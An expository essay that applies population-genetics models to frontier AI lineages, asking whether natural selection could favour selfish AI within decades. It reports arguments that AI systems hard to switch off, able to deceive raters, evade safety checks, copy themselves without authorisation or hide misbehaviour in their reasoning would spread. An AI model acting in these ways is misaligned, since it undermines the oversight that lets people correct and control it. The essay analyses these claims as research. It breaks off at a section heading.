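# Effective population size and generation counts in frontier AI lineages

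## Selection, drift and effective population size

In a small population, luck in who leaves descendants can outweigh a real advantage. This basic result of population genetics limits natural selection, and it matters for artificial intelligence because some writers expect natural selection to shape AI systems as it shaped organisms. Developers copy, alter and discard models, and the models that people keep using and building on leave more successors than the rest.

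The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, come from a few developers. They form lineages such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, in which each model takes weights (the numbers set during training), data, methods or goals from its predecessor. A rough count gives about ten lineages and perhaps a dozen generations, where a generation is one round of replacing models with their successors, but both figures are disputed. Whether selection can outweigh chance in a population this small and young depends on how large the advantages are and on the effective population size, written N_e. Biologists developed the theory for genes, but it applies to any population whose members leave different numbers of descendants and pass on some of their traits.

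### The Wright–Fisher model

A variant is a version of a trait that some members of a population carry and others lack. In genetics it is usually an allele, one form of a gene; among AI models it might be a training method or a tendency to flatter the user. The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage of carriers over non-carriers per generation, and it is negative when carriers are at a disadvantage. At s = 0.1, carriers leave an average of 11 descendants for every 10 that the same number of non-carriers leave.

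The Wright–Fisher model is the standard model of a variant's fate. It assumes a fixed population size N and generations that do not overlap. Each member of the new generation is a copy of a member of the old one, drawn independently at random, with carriers of the variant weighted 1 + s and all others weighted 1. If a fraction p of the old generation carries the variant, each new member carries it with probability p(1 + s)/(1 + sp), which is close to p + s·p(1−p) for small s. The number of carriers in the new generation therefore follows a binomial distribution with N trials.

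Suppose one member of a population of ten carries a new variant that doesn't affect reproduction, and each of the ten members of the next generation is a copy of a randomly chosen member. The chance that none of them carries the variant is 0.9^10, or 35%. The chance that exactly one does is 39%, and the chance that more than one does is 26%. A 10% reproductive advantage lowers the chance of immediate loss only to 32%. Geneticists use the term drift for this random change in a variant's frequency. If no new variants arise, drift continues until the variant disappears or every member carries it, which is called fixation.

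### The drift threshold

In each generation, selection changes the expected value of the frequency p by s·p(1−p), and sampling adds a random change with a mean of zero and a variance of p(1−p)/N. Real populations do not reproduce exactly as the Wright–Fisher model assumes, so geneticists replace N in the variance with N_e, the size of an idealised population that would show as much random change per generation as the real one. Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, an expository blog post, derives the drift threshold by dividing the selection term by this variance, which cancels p(1−p) and leaves N_e·s. Selection largely determines the variant's fate when N_e·s is far above 1, while the variant behaves almost as if it had no effect on reproduction when the product is far below 1. The drift threshold is the crossover between these two cases, at an advantage of about 1/N_e.

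Dividing an average by a variance needs justification, because the typical size of a random change is the square root of the variance. With N_e = 10, s = 0.1 and half the population carrying the variant, selection adds 2.5 percentage points in one generation, while the typical random change is about 16 points. But the changes from selection all go in the same direction, while the random changes partly cancel. Over t generations, selection adds roughly t·s·p(1−p), while the typical total random change is only about √(t·p(1−p)/N_e). Drift alone takes on the order of N_e generations to carry a common variant to fixation or loss, so selection has roughly that long to have a noticeable effect. At t = N_e, the two totals are equal when s = 2/N_e for a variant that half the population carries. This is the same order of magnitude as the earlier threshold, which therefore assumes that selection and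 drift act for on the order of N_e generations.

Textbooks variously give the selection coefficient, s, above which selection outweighs drift as 1/N_e, 1/(2N_e) or 1/(4N_e). Part of the difference comes from the number of gene copies. Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, carry one copy of each gene and diploid ones, such as humans, carry two, so N diploids hold 2N copies and the sampling noise is half as large. Lanfear, Kokko and Eyre-Walker (2013), in *Population size and the rate of evolution*, therefore use 1/N_e for haploids and 1/(2N_e) for diploids. The rest of the difference comes from the criterion used to set the threshold. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, set it where the simple formulas for a neutral and a favoured variant give the same chance of fixation, which is 1/(2N_e) for haploids and 1/(4N_e) for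 diploids. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, used a stricter criterion, requiring N_e·s to exceed 2 before treating selection as dominant.

These conventions differ by up to a factor of eight. For N_e = 10, they put the threshold anywhere between 2.5% and 20%. That range is tolerable because the threshold is not a sharp line; Lanfear and colleagues describe the effects of mutations as a continuum that biologists divide into categories for convenience. Each AI model has a single set of weights, so the haploid convention, 1/N_e, is the natural one to use. With N_e = 10, this gives a threshold of 10%. An advantage of 1% is well below that and an advantage of 100% is well above it, but the threshold is too imprecise to support an argument that depends on the difference between 8% and 12%.

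### Kimura's fixation probability

A threshold separates regimes but does not give odds. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, supplied them by treating the frequency of a variant as a continuous random process. The idea behind the derivation is short. Let u(p) be the probability that a variant now at frequency p eventually reaches fixation. This probability must equal the average of what it will be one generation later, since nothing else can happen in between. Writing that condition out with the average change s·p(1−p) and the variance p(1−p)/N_e gives, once p(1−p) has cancelled, the equation s·u′ + u″/(2N_e) = 0. A variant that nobody carries has no chance and one that everybody carries has already succeeded, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The solution is

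u(p) = (1 − e^(−2N_e·s·p)) / (1 − e^(−2N_e·s)).

A single new variant starts at p = 1/N. If N_e equals N, its chance of fixation is

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

the haploid form that *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* also uses. The table gives illustrative values from this formula for a population of ten and for one of a million.

| Selection coefficient s | Chance of fixation, N = 10 | Chance of fixation, N = 1,000,000 |
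|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.5% | effectively zero |
| −0.01 | 9% | effectively zero |
| 0 (neutral) | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 63% |

In the population of ten, a 1% advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over from 10% to 11%, a difference too small to notice in practice. A 10% advantage, right at the threshold, doubles the chance, but the variant still disappears about four times in five. The better variant becomes the likely winner only at 50%.

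A 10% advantage raises a variant's chance of fixation far more in a large population than in a small one. Compared with a neutral variant, it doubles the chance among ten members and multiplies it by about 180,000 among a million. The resulting chance is still slightly lower among a million than among ten. It is only 18% because a new variant exists in a single copy, which is easily lost whatever the population size. Joshi and colleagues put the probability that a slightly favoured mutant disappears in its first generation at about 37% in a large population of constant size. A large population makes up for such losses when the same useful variant arises repeatedly, whereas in a small population it may arise only once.

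Some of these figures are only approximate, because Kimura assumed a fairly large population and small changes per generation. A population of ten with an advantage of 50% fits neither assumption well. Even in a very large population, the formula gives slightly too high a probability when the advantage is that large. For a variant that leaves 1.5 descendants on average, with Poisson-distributed (purely random) offspring numbers, the exact answer is 58%, but the formula gives 63%. The result also depends on the model. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) analyses the Moran process, in which one member at a time dies and a copy of another takes its place. The exact formula for that process is (1 − e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−Ns)), which is Kimura's formula without the factors of two. For ten members and a 10% advantage, it gives 15% instead of 21%.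 The number of descendants per member varies more in the Moran process, so a population of the same size has about twice the drift.

The classical formula also assumes a constant N. When Joshi and colleagues let the spread of a variant change total population size, they found that fixation could become much more likely than the formula predicts, and in some cases less likely. The change in size while the variant was still rare mattered most. An AI counterpart would be a method that enlarges the whole market for models as it spreads.

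### Why effective size is usually below the headcount

So far N_e and N have been the same, which is almost never true of a living population. N_e can be defined using the probability that two randomly chosen members of the next generation share a parent. In the Wright–Fisher model with no selection, this probability is 1/N, because whichever parent the first one has, the second is equally likely to have any of the N parents. In other populations, N_e is the number that makes the probability equal to 1/N_e.

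Unequal reproduction raises the chance that two random members of the next generation share a parent. Suppose four parents account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of that generation. The probability that both members descend from the first parent is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and for the other parents it is 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. The sum is 0.30, so N_e is 1/0.30, or about 3.3 instead of 4. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, a paper on errors in protein synthesis, uses an equivalent formula, N_e = N/(1 + e²), where e² is the variance in reproductive success divided by the square of its mean. For these four parents e² is 0.2, so N_e is 4/1.2, which is also about 3.3.

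Stronger skew lowers N_e further and makes a beneficial variant less likely to reach fixation. If one parent out of ten produces 70% of the next generation and the other nine split the remainder equally, N_e is 2. If this happens in every generation and the dominant parent is random each time, a new variant with a 50% advantage has about a 21% chance of fixation instead of 63%, according to the version of Kimura's formula that keeps N and N_e separate.

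Bottlenecks also lower N_e. The appropriate average over several generations is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. A population that numbers 10, 10, 2 and 10 in successive generations has an effective size of 5, although its ordinary average is 8. Later growth does not restore the variants lost in the small generation.

The sampling model also treats each member's luck as independent. This assumption fails when members succeed or fail together, like plants in a field under the same frost or models from a company that loses its funding. Ten models that belong to three such companies may amount to only about three independent draws. When all carriers of a variant share the same luck, it does not average out, even in a large population. *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* derives a threshold for such noise that can lie far above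 the classical one. Kimura had already analyzed a related case, in which a variant's advantage varies randomly from generation to generation. If the average advantage is a tenth of its variance, a variant that starts at 1% of a very large population has only about a 3% chance of taking over, whereas a constant advantage would make this almost certain.

The discussion above concerns inequality that comes from luck. Inequality that comes from a heritable advantage is selection and is counted in s, which is why the correction in *Not Quite Lost in Translation* covers only non-genetic variation in fitness. The distinction is easy to miss in a table of shares. In the example of the four parents, suppose the one with 40% owes its share to a trait that its descendants inherit. The other three average 20% each, so the trait doubles reproduction and s is 1, several times the drift threshold of about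 0.3 that an N_e of 3.3 implies. If the 40% was a fluke, s is 0 and the unequal shares only add to the noise. Anyone who lowers N_e because one lineage dominates, without first checking why it dominates, may be treating an effect of selection as evidence against it.

### The Price equation

The fixation formula follows one variant with a fixed advantage. Many questions about AI concern the average of some trait across a whole population, and there the traits may also change between a model and its successor. The American population geneticist George Price found a compact way to separate the two sources of change, which Price (1970) published in *Selection and Covariance*. In words: the change in a population's average trait equals a selection part, which depends on whether members with more of the trait leave more descendants, plus a transmission part, which depends on how descendants differ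 from their parents. In symbols,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄,

where z is a member's trait value, w the number of descendants it leaves, Δz the average difference between its descendants and itself, and a bar marks a population mean. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of w and z go together, and E is the average over the parents. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) explains the split as an ordinary rule for differences: let the frequencies change while the trait values stay put, then let the trait values change with the frequencies held still.

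Suppose the four parents score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on some trait, averaging 2.5, and contribute 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the next generation as before. If all descendants matched their parents, the new average would be 3.0, so the selection part is +0.5. If descendants score 0.2 below their parents on average, the transmission part is −0.2 and the average rises by 0.3. When a developer deliberately changes a trait in every successor, the change is counted in the transmission part, even if selection favours the old value.

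Nothing in the equation is specific to biology. Price gave the example of students on a course. If their IQs stay the same, the selection part alone gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who finish. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, recounts that the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen criticised this generality, dismissing the equation as a tautology that is true of any population and therefore uninformative. Frank, who had used the word first, accepts that the equation is an identity and that its general form cannot follow a population through several rounds of selection without further assumptions. He values it because it separates the change due to selection from the rest. That seems right for AI, where the size of each part is in dispute, though the equation cannot supply either number.

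The equation also does not separate luck from advantage. The w in the selection part is the number of descendants that members actually leave, so a model that prospered by accident raises the covariance just as a deservedly popular one does. Fruit of Preterition treats the equation as a statement about expected change and adds a random error, whose variance is the variance of the trait (weighted by expected contributions) divided by N_e. With the four scores above, and four successors drawn independently with those shares as probabilities, the error has a typical size of 0.5, which is as large as the selection part. With a million successors, it would be 0.001.

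### Weak effects and many traits at once

Two results in population genetics show how much population size matters when advantages are modest. Kimura's neutral theory of 1968 held that most molecular evolution comes from mutations whose fate depends on drift. In 1973, Tomoko Ohta extended it with the nearly neutral theory, which covers mutations with effects so small that both drift and selection influence their fate. Ohta calls these "borderline mutations" in a World Economic Forum article (2015). Slightly harmful mutations are much more common than slightly helpful ones, so the theory predicts that small populations should accumulate more of the harmful ones than large populations do. In the table above, a variant with a 1% handicap is almost as likely as a neutral one to take over a population of ten, but has no realistic chance in a population of a million.

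*Near-Neutrality, Robustness, and Epigenetics* (Ohta, 2011) reviews evidence that comes largely from comparing DNA changes that alter a protein with "silent" changes that leave it the same. Rodents tend to have large populations and primates small ones. In 49 genes, rodents had accumulated many more silent changes than primates, but the gap in protein-altering changes was much smaller, as expected if selection removes slightly harmful changes more effectively in rodents. A study of closely related yeasts found that differences in population size alone could account for differences in the strength of selection between isolated groups. Adaptation continued despite drift. In one analysis of fruit flies, about half of the amino-acid changes were nearly neutral, yet selection had favoured about 95% of the differences fixed between two species.

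The other result is a limit on how many favourable variants selection can spread at once. Kimura's 1995 paper starts from the fact that selection works by elimination, and that a population can sustain losing only a limited fraction, L, of its members per generation. If n favourable variants are spreading at once, they share this loss, and the advantage available to each is about −ln(1−L)/n. Requiring that advantage to exceed 2/N_e gives a ceiling on n of −(N_e/2)·ln(1−L). For large mammals Kimura took L to be at most 0.1, which puts the ceiling at about 5% of N_e. With L = 0.5 it is about 35%.

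In a hypothetical population with N_e = 10, the ceiling is three traits if half the population fails in each generation, and less than one if a tenth does. Kimura derived the ceiling for randomly mating diploids, in which genes at different places can spread more or less independently, so the numbers apply only loosely to AI, where a lineage that copies a whole model passes on many traits as a bundle. Lanfear and colleagues describe how, in organisms, such bundling makes favourable mutations that arise in different individuals compete with one another, and how a strongly favoured mutation can carry slightly harmful neighbouring mutations to fixation.

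## The case that selection will shape AI within decades

Some researchers expect natural selection to change AI systems a great deal within a human lifetime. They claim that AI development already meets the conditions for selection. They also forecast that selection will become much faster and stronger if AI systems begin to copy and modify themselves with little human involvement. Most of the alarming predictions depend on this forecast.

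### Three conditions for selection

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals must differ in their traits (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and different variants must spread at different rates (differential fitness). Like the Price equation, these conditions are not specific to biology, and Hendrycks applies them to ideas, products and software.

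Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because many will develop side by side, rather than one suddenly outclassing the rest. Individuals will fine-tune assistants for their own needs, armies will build systems for defence, and companies will want systems that maximise profit. The population in this argument is therefore all AI agents in use, including customised ones, and is far larger than the ten or so frontier lineages.

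Retention is easy to satisfy, because any resemblance between successive versions is enough. Even a model trained from scratch inherits architectures, datasets and training environments from earlier ones. Differential fitness is just as broad, since it covers imitation as well as copying. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which lost its users. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

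None of the three conditions concerns population size. Ten models can meet all of them even if chance determines which ones leave successors, so Hendrycks needs a further argument that selection is strong. He argues that companies and armies compete, and that those that refuse to hand work to more effective AIs will lose to those that hand it over. He expects the resulting pressures to "become intense" and possibly dominant.

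Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later deep-learning systems were more capable but much harder to understand, and large language models acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. This history suggests that developers tend to choose performance over transparency when the two conflict. However, it is a poor measure of selection among competing models, because developers across the field changed methods on purpose.

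Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread, where "selfish" describes behaviour that propagates an AI at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. For example, an AI can spread by seeming more useful than it is. Human raters reward answers they believe to be true, so training can favour answers that match the raters' mistakes. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an AI that gains resources can use them to get adopted more widely. Weak constraints also help an AI spread by leaving it more options. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected.

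Hendrycks concedes that such an agent may seldom use the extra options, so its advantage may be small. Suppose they help in 1% of tasks and raise its success there by half. If reproduction is proportional to average success, the selection coefficient is only 0.5%, far below the 10% drift threshold for an effective population of ten.

Most of Hendrycks's conclusions are conditional. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force" and that global coordination could prevent this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, states without qualification that the conditions for natural selection "apply to AIs". That claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that selection outweighs drift.

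### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related case in PNAS. They expect "evolvable AI" to emerge soon. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines it as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they do not claim AI already evolves in this way, a claim he attributes to Hendrycks.

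Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, programs succeed by spreading in an open environment. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes their examples. AutoML-Zero, a breeder system, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. Tierra, an ecosystem system, was designed by Tom Ray more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, with no goal set from outside. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by parasites of the parasites.

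Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence or intent, but its programs reproduced on their own over many generations, and frontier models do not. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, is closer to current practice. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the result is useful or interesting. The agents get better at modifying themselves as well as at coding. Boudry objects that this is breeding, because people still choose the tests.

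Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not think breeding AI is safe either. Farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not make the animals harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this makes AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

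They also argue that people other than a model's first developer act as breeders. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they describe communities built around open weights, where models are easy to copy and modify, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions succeed. A company may select for docility while a downstream platform selects for engagement and an attacker selects for offensive capability. This affects population size because derivative models count as well as the frontier lineages. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding.

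### How fast AI could evolve

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. In a scenario he labels hypothetical, AIs run the development of new AIs, and several generations could pass within minutes and "millions or billions" within a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. No one trains a frontier model that fast, so the figures make sense only if a generation is a small edit to an existing system.

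*Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that although code copies in milliseconds, new hardware to run it could take days to produce. A generation of days would still be far shorter than a human generation of about two decades.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put more weight on how much each generation can achieve. AI systems can pass on what they have learned, whereas organisms mostly depend on random mutation. AI systems can also recombine useful changes by merging models or sharing adapters (small sets of add-on weights), and they can borrow code from unrelated systems, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three suggest that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

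All of this could make AI change quickly even in a small population. But much of the change would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, so faster change is not the same as stronger selection. Faster change contributes to selection indirectly, by supplying a larger number of useful variants for it to act on.

In their reply, the three biologists and AI researchers call for "restrained confidence" about the timescale, since developers disclose little and AI progress may accelerate itself. They base their call for immediate regulation on the precautionary principle and the possible collapse of society, so they do not need to prove that selection will outweigh drift by any particular year.

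### Self-promoting machines in a market

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes asked whether ordinary market forces would stop AI that favours its own production. In their model, firms run machines whose output can become either consumer goods or new machines. Each machine's software determines the split, and new machines inherit that software. In the efficient economy, each machine produces exactly one replacement and the rest of its output goes to people. A small software error might make a machine produce slightly more than one replacement.

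If buyers know exactly what software a machine runs, self-promoting machines sell at a lower price, firms use them less, and they disappear. But suppose buyers have only a noisy signal of each machine's output. A machine that diverts a small extra amount ε to reproduction gains an advantage roughly proportional to ε. As ε shrinks, its signal becomes harder to distinguish from an efficient machine's, and Ely and Szentes show that the market penalty then falls much faster than the advantage.

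Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 50ε². At ε = 10%, the machine gains 10% and loses 50%, so it dies out. At ε = 1%, it gains 1% and loses 0.5%, so it spreads. Other small errors can then spread in the same way. Ely and Szentes conclude that even the slightest lack of transparency destabilises every efficient equilibrium. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only more machines and humans consume nothing.

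The model treats machines as a continuous quantity and assumes that each firm is too small to affect prices. Reproduction involves no drift, as in an infinite population, so any positive advantage is enough for a type of machine to spread. In the illustration, the net advantage is at most 0.5%, at ε = 1%, and better monitoring would reduce it. Selection would not reliably favour a machine with that advantage in an effective population of ten, but it would in an economy with millions of independent machines. At a constant 0.5% advantage, such machines would take about 920 generations to grow from 1% to half of all machines.

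### Helping people as insurance

Selection need not favour selfish AI. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao examine when that would be true. In their model, a lineage consists of many instances that share an inherited policy, and each instance is a fixed amount of computing power. An instance can put all its resources into replication or spend a fraction c of them on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour.

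Instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can hit all of them at once. If people then prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a fault. Helping people in general brings a lineage no other advantage, because its rivals share the benefits of a larger or richer human population.

Let F be the chance of a shared failure per generation, q the accuracy with which people direct restoration to helpful instances, and a the lineage's capacity to restore itself as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. When q is above one half and people offer no other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that gives the fastest long-run growth is

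F/c − (1 − F)(1 − q + a)/(2q − 1),

with negative values counted as zero and values above 1 as 1. Take F = 2% and c = 10%. With perfect accuracy and a lineage that cannot restore itself, the best share is 20%. Such a lineage gives up 2% of its growth in each normal generation, but a lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. The best share falls to about 15% at an accuracy of 95%, and to zero at about 86%. Even with perfect accuracy, it reaches zero once the lineage's own restoration capacity is about a fifth of the human capacity. If people also reward helpful instances in normal times, and the rewards cover the cost of helping, selection favours full alignment.

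Lo and Zhao find several ways the insurance can lose its value. Lineages can put resources into restoring themselves, and once those resources protect them more than helping humans would, selection abruptly favors self-restoration instead. If the AI population grows while humans' capacity to restore systems stays fixed, there may be too little of that capacity for each lineage. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and its benefits go to everyone. Even where some alignment survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline.

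Penalties for selfish behaviour can also backfire. If evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties may favour systems that only appear aligned. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and strong optimisation led the models to hide it. This happened during training, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show that lineages compete this way.

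Like Ely and Szentes, Lo and Zhao assume infinite populations, with each lineage a continuum of instances. The only chance event that affects a lineage's growth is whether a shared failure occurs, so the model leaves out the drift that comes from small numbers. The insurance from mixing helpful and selfish behaviour also requires instances to act independently. If all copies of a model behave alike in each generation, the mixture loses its advantage, and a policy of always doing one or the other generally grows fastest.

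The results also concern the long run, and one of Lo and Zhao's simulations ran for 100,000 generations. They treat the speed of selection separately and count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. With a 2% chance of failure per generation, a dozen generations pass without a failure 78% of the time. If that happens, the lineage that never helps ends up about 27% larger than the one with a 20% aligned share. The chance of no failure is still 60% over 25 generations, but falls to 9% over 120. So within a few decades, which lineage wins may depend on whether a failure happens to occur.

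### Answers to the small-numbers objection

Selection could shape AI even in small populations, because some advantages could be very large. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a safety check removes nine in ten ordinary variants and none of those that can evade it. Evaders then leave ten times as many successors, a selection coefficient of 9, which is far above the drift threshold even in a population of ten. This requires that a variant able to evade the check already exists. The argument also gives little reason to expect selection for traits like a slightly weaker constraint, which may help only occasionally.

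Autonomous copying would change both effective population size and generation counts. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. But The Brighter Side of News, in its account of their April paper, says they describe known agents as incapable of full self-replication. The two statements are probably compatible, since people still maintain the systems on which the copies run. Müller and colleagues see the copying as a route into the ecosystem scenario and do not present it as a result of evolution.

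If copying of this kind raised the effective population to a million, the drift threshold would fall to 0.0001%. Shorter generations would matter as much. The 920 generations in the market illustration would take 230 years at three months each, but two and a half years at one day each. Selection would still require heritable differences between the copies, and copies that fail together add less to the effective population than the same number of copies that fail independently.

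Another answer is that the main predictions concern conditions AI has not yet reached. Developers already use evolutionary search, and AI has copied itself in tests, but Hendrycks's millions of generations, the uncontrolled ecosystem and the machine economy are still predictions. A dozen generations of frontier models under human control cannot refute a forecast about AI that reproduces without that control. But the claim of "within decades" then depends on a forecast of when AI will begin to reproduce that way, which population genetics cannot provide.

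It may also be hard to tell when those conditions have arrived. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators cannot easily apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to existing AI risk management, covering both the model and the whole system around it.

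## The case that there are too few lineages and generations

Hendrycks and Müller's group mostly forecast what would happen if AI reproduced with little human control. Frontier AI does not reproduce that way today. It has few lineages and a short history, so selection among those lineages may have very little effect.

The clearest forerunner of this objection is *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Perry Metzger's prediction that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger reasoned that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure, and Yudkowsky asked how much pressure they produce.

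### Why corporations barely evolve

Yudkowsky argues that selection builds complex adaptations only under conditions much stricter than Lewontin's three. Individuals must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The link between characteristics and reproduction must persist, and descendants must closely resemble even distant ancestors. New individuals must frequently make up a significant fraction of the population, and all of these conditions must hold for many generations.

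Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die. But much of a company's character comes from its key officers, and a spin-off can't get a copy of its parent's chief executive. If great-great-grandchildren barely resemble their great-great-grandparents, no more than about four generations of selection can accumulate, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.

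Even if corporations copied themselves as faithfully as DNA does, they would still have had too few generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can another gene that depends on it arise. (The figure matches a standard approximation, 2·ln(N)/s, for a population of 100,000.) Corporations would be at most ten generations into this process.

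Yudkowsky accepts that corporations undergo selection, since incompetent ones go bankrupt. He compares this to the absence from the night sky of stars that exploded early. Later stars do not inherit the survivors' longevity, so it does not accumulate. He also compares how much information human design and bankruptcy contribute to a company's features, measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Human designers propose changes that take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, while bankruptcy adds only a handful.

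By a similar calculation, selection would supply little information to AI lineages. If half the models in each generation leave no successors, selection supplies at most one bit per generation, or 12 bits over 12 generations. That is enough to pick one design out of about 4,000, but a page of code contains thousands of bits.

Selection also requires variation. In the Price equation, the effect of selection depends on the covariance between a trait and success, which shrinks as the trait varies less, even if the trait still predicts success perfectly. If ten rival models score between 49 and 51 out of 100 on some tendency, selection alone cannot raise the average above 51. Yudkowsky applies this point to self-copying nanodevices, which would hardly evolve, however many there were, if designers encrypted the copying instructions so that any single error scrambled them completely. Exact copies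 of a model's weights are similar, because they increase the number of models without adding variation.

### The argument for frontier AI

No one seems to have published a full version of this argument for frontier AI. It combines standard population genetics with Yudkowsky's reasoning:

1. Selection reliably spreads a heritable advantage only if the advantage is well above the drift threshold, about 1/N_e.
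2. There are about ten frontier lineages, so N_e is probably ten or less and the threshold is at least about 10%.
3. These lineages have passed through about a dozen generations, and the next few decades will add tens or hundreds, not thousands.
4. Arguments that selection will make AI dangerous rely on small advantages accumulating.
5. These arguments therefore give little reason to expect selection among frontier lineages to make AI dangerous within decades.

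Suppose half of ten lineages carry a tendency with a 1% advantage. Under the Wright–Fisher model, a dozen generations of selection raise its expected share from 50% to about 52%. Chance typically moves the share up or down by about 42 percentage points, and by then, more often than not, either all the lineages carry the tendency or none do. An observer would have to rerun this history more than 2,000 times before the effect of selection reached twice the standard error. People can observe only one history, so they couldn't detect the effect of such a weak advantage.

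Selection can still occur with so few lineages. The 1% advantage has an effect on average, and a large advantage can win. A variant that doubles reproduction and starts in one lineage out of ten takes over about four times in five. The argument therefore rules out confident predictions about weak tendencies but not strong ones, and it depends on treating lineages as the population.

A short history limits what selection can do, even in a very large population. Lo and Zhao used a model without drift to simulate what happens when people stop both penalising selfish behaviour and rewarding helpful behaviour. The simulated populations were mostly helpful at the start, after 40 generations of such control. In the three cases they ran, selection then favoured a mix with 20% to 48% helpful behaviour. The median time to come within five percentage points of that mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations,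 or 12 to 45 human generations at 50 AI generations per human generation. Over the first human generation, the helpful share still averaged at least 87%.

Selection can work faster when the favoured type is already common. In another example, helping lowers fitness by 5% per generation and brings nothing in return. The ratio of fully helpful to fully selfish instances falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 generations, but after a dozen it is still at 54%. Even this decline assumes a population large enough for a 5% advantage to outweigh drift, and ten lineages are too few.

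### Drift inside a lineage

The published argument closest to the small-numbers argument applies the Wright–Fisher model to a different population, the individual examples in a training sample. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) studies models that train on their predecessors' outputs. He treats a model's knowledge as a collection of common and rare items. Each new model trains on only a finite sample of its parent's output, so rare items can disappear by chance.

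Diversity in this model, measured as the probability that two randomly chosen items differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the sample size. After a dozen generations, 94% of it remains with 200 examples, but only 28% with ten. Real networks lose diversity both faster and slower than this formula gives. When Gilestro trained an image generator repeatedly on its own drawings of digits, the number of distinct kinds fell from thirty to one within fifteen generations. This was faster than expected from drift alone, because the network concentrated on the most common kinds. Adding about 10% real images in each generation preserved all thirty.

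Drift can therefore change AI systems, but these experiments do not measure how strongly it acts on competition between developers. A frontier model is trained on an enormous sample even when only ten such models exist, so an estimate of N_e for the training sample cannot simply replace an estimate for the population of models, or vice versa.

### Cowen's request for a model

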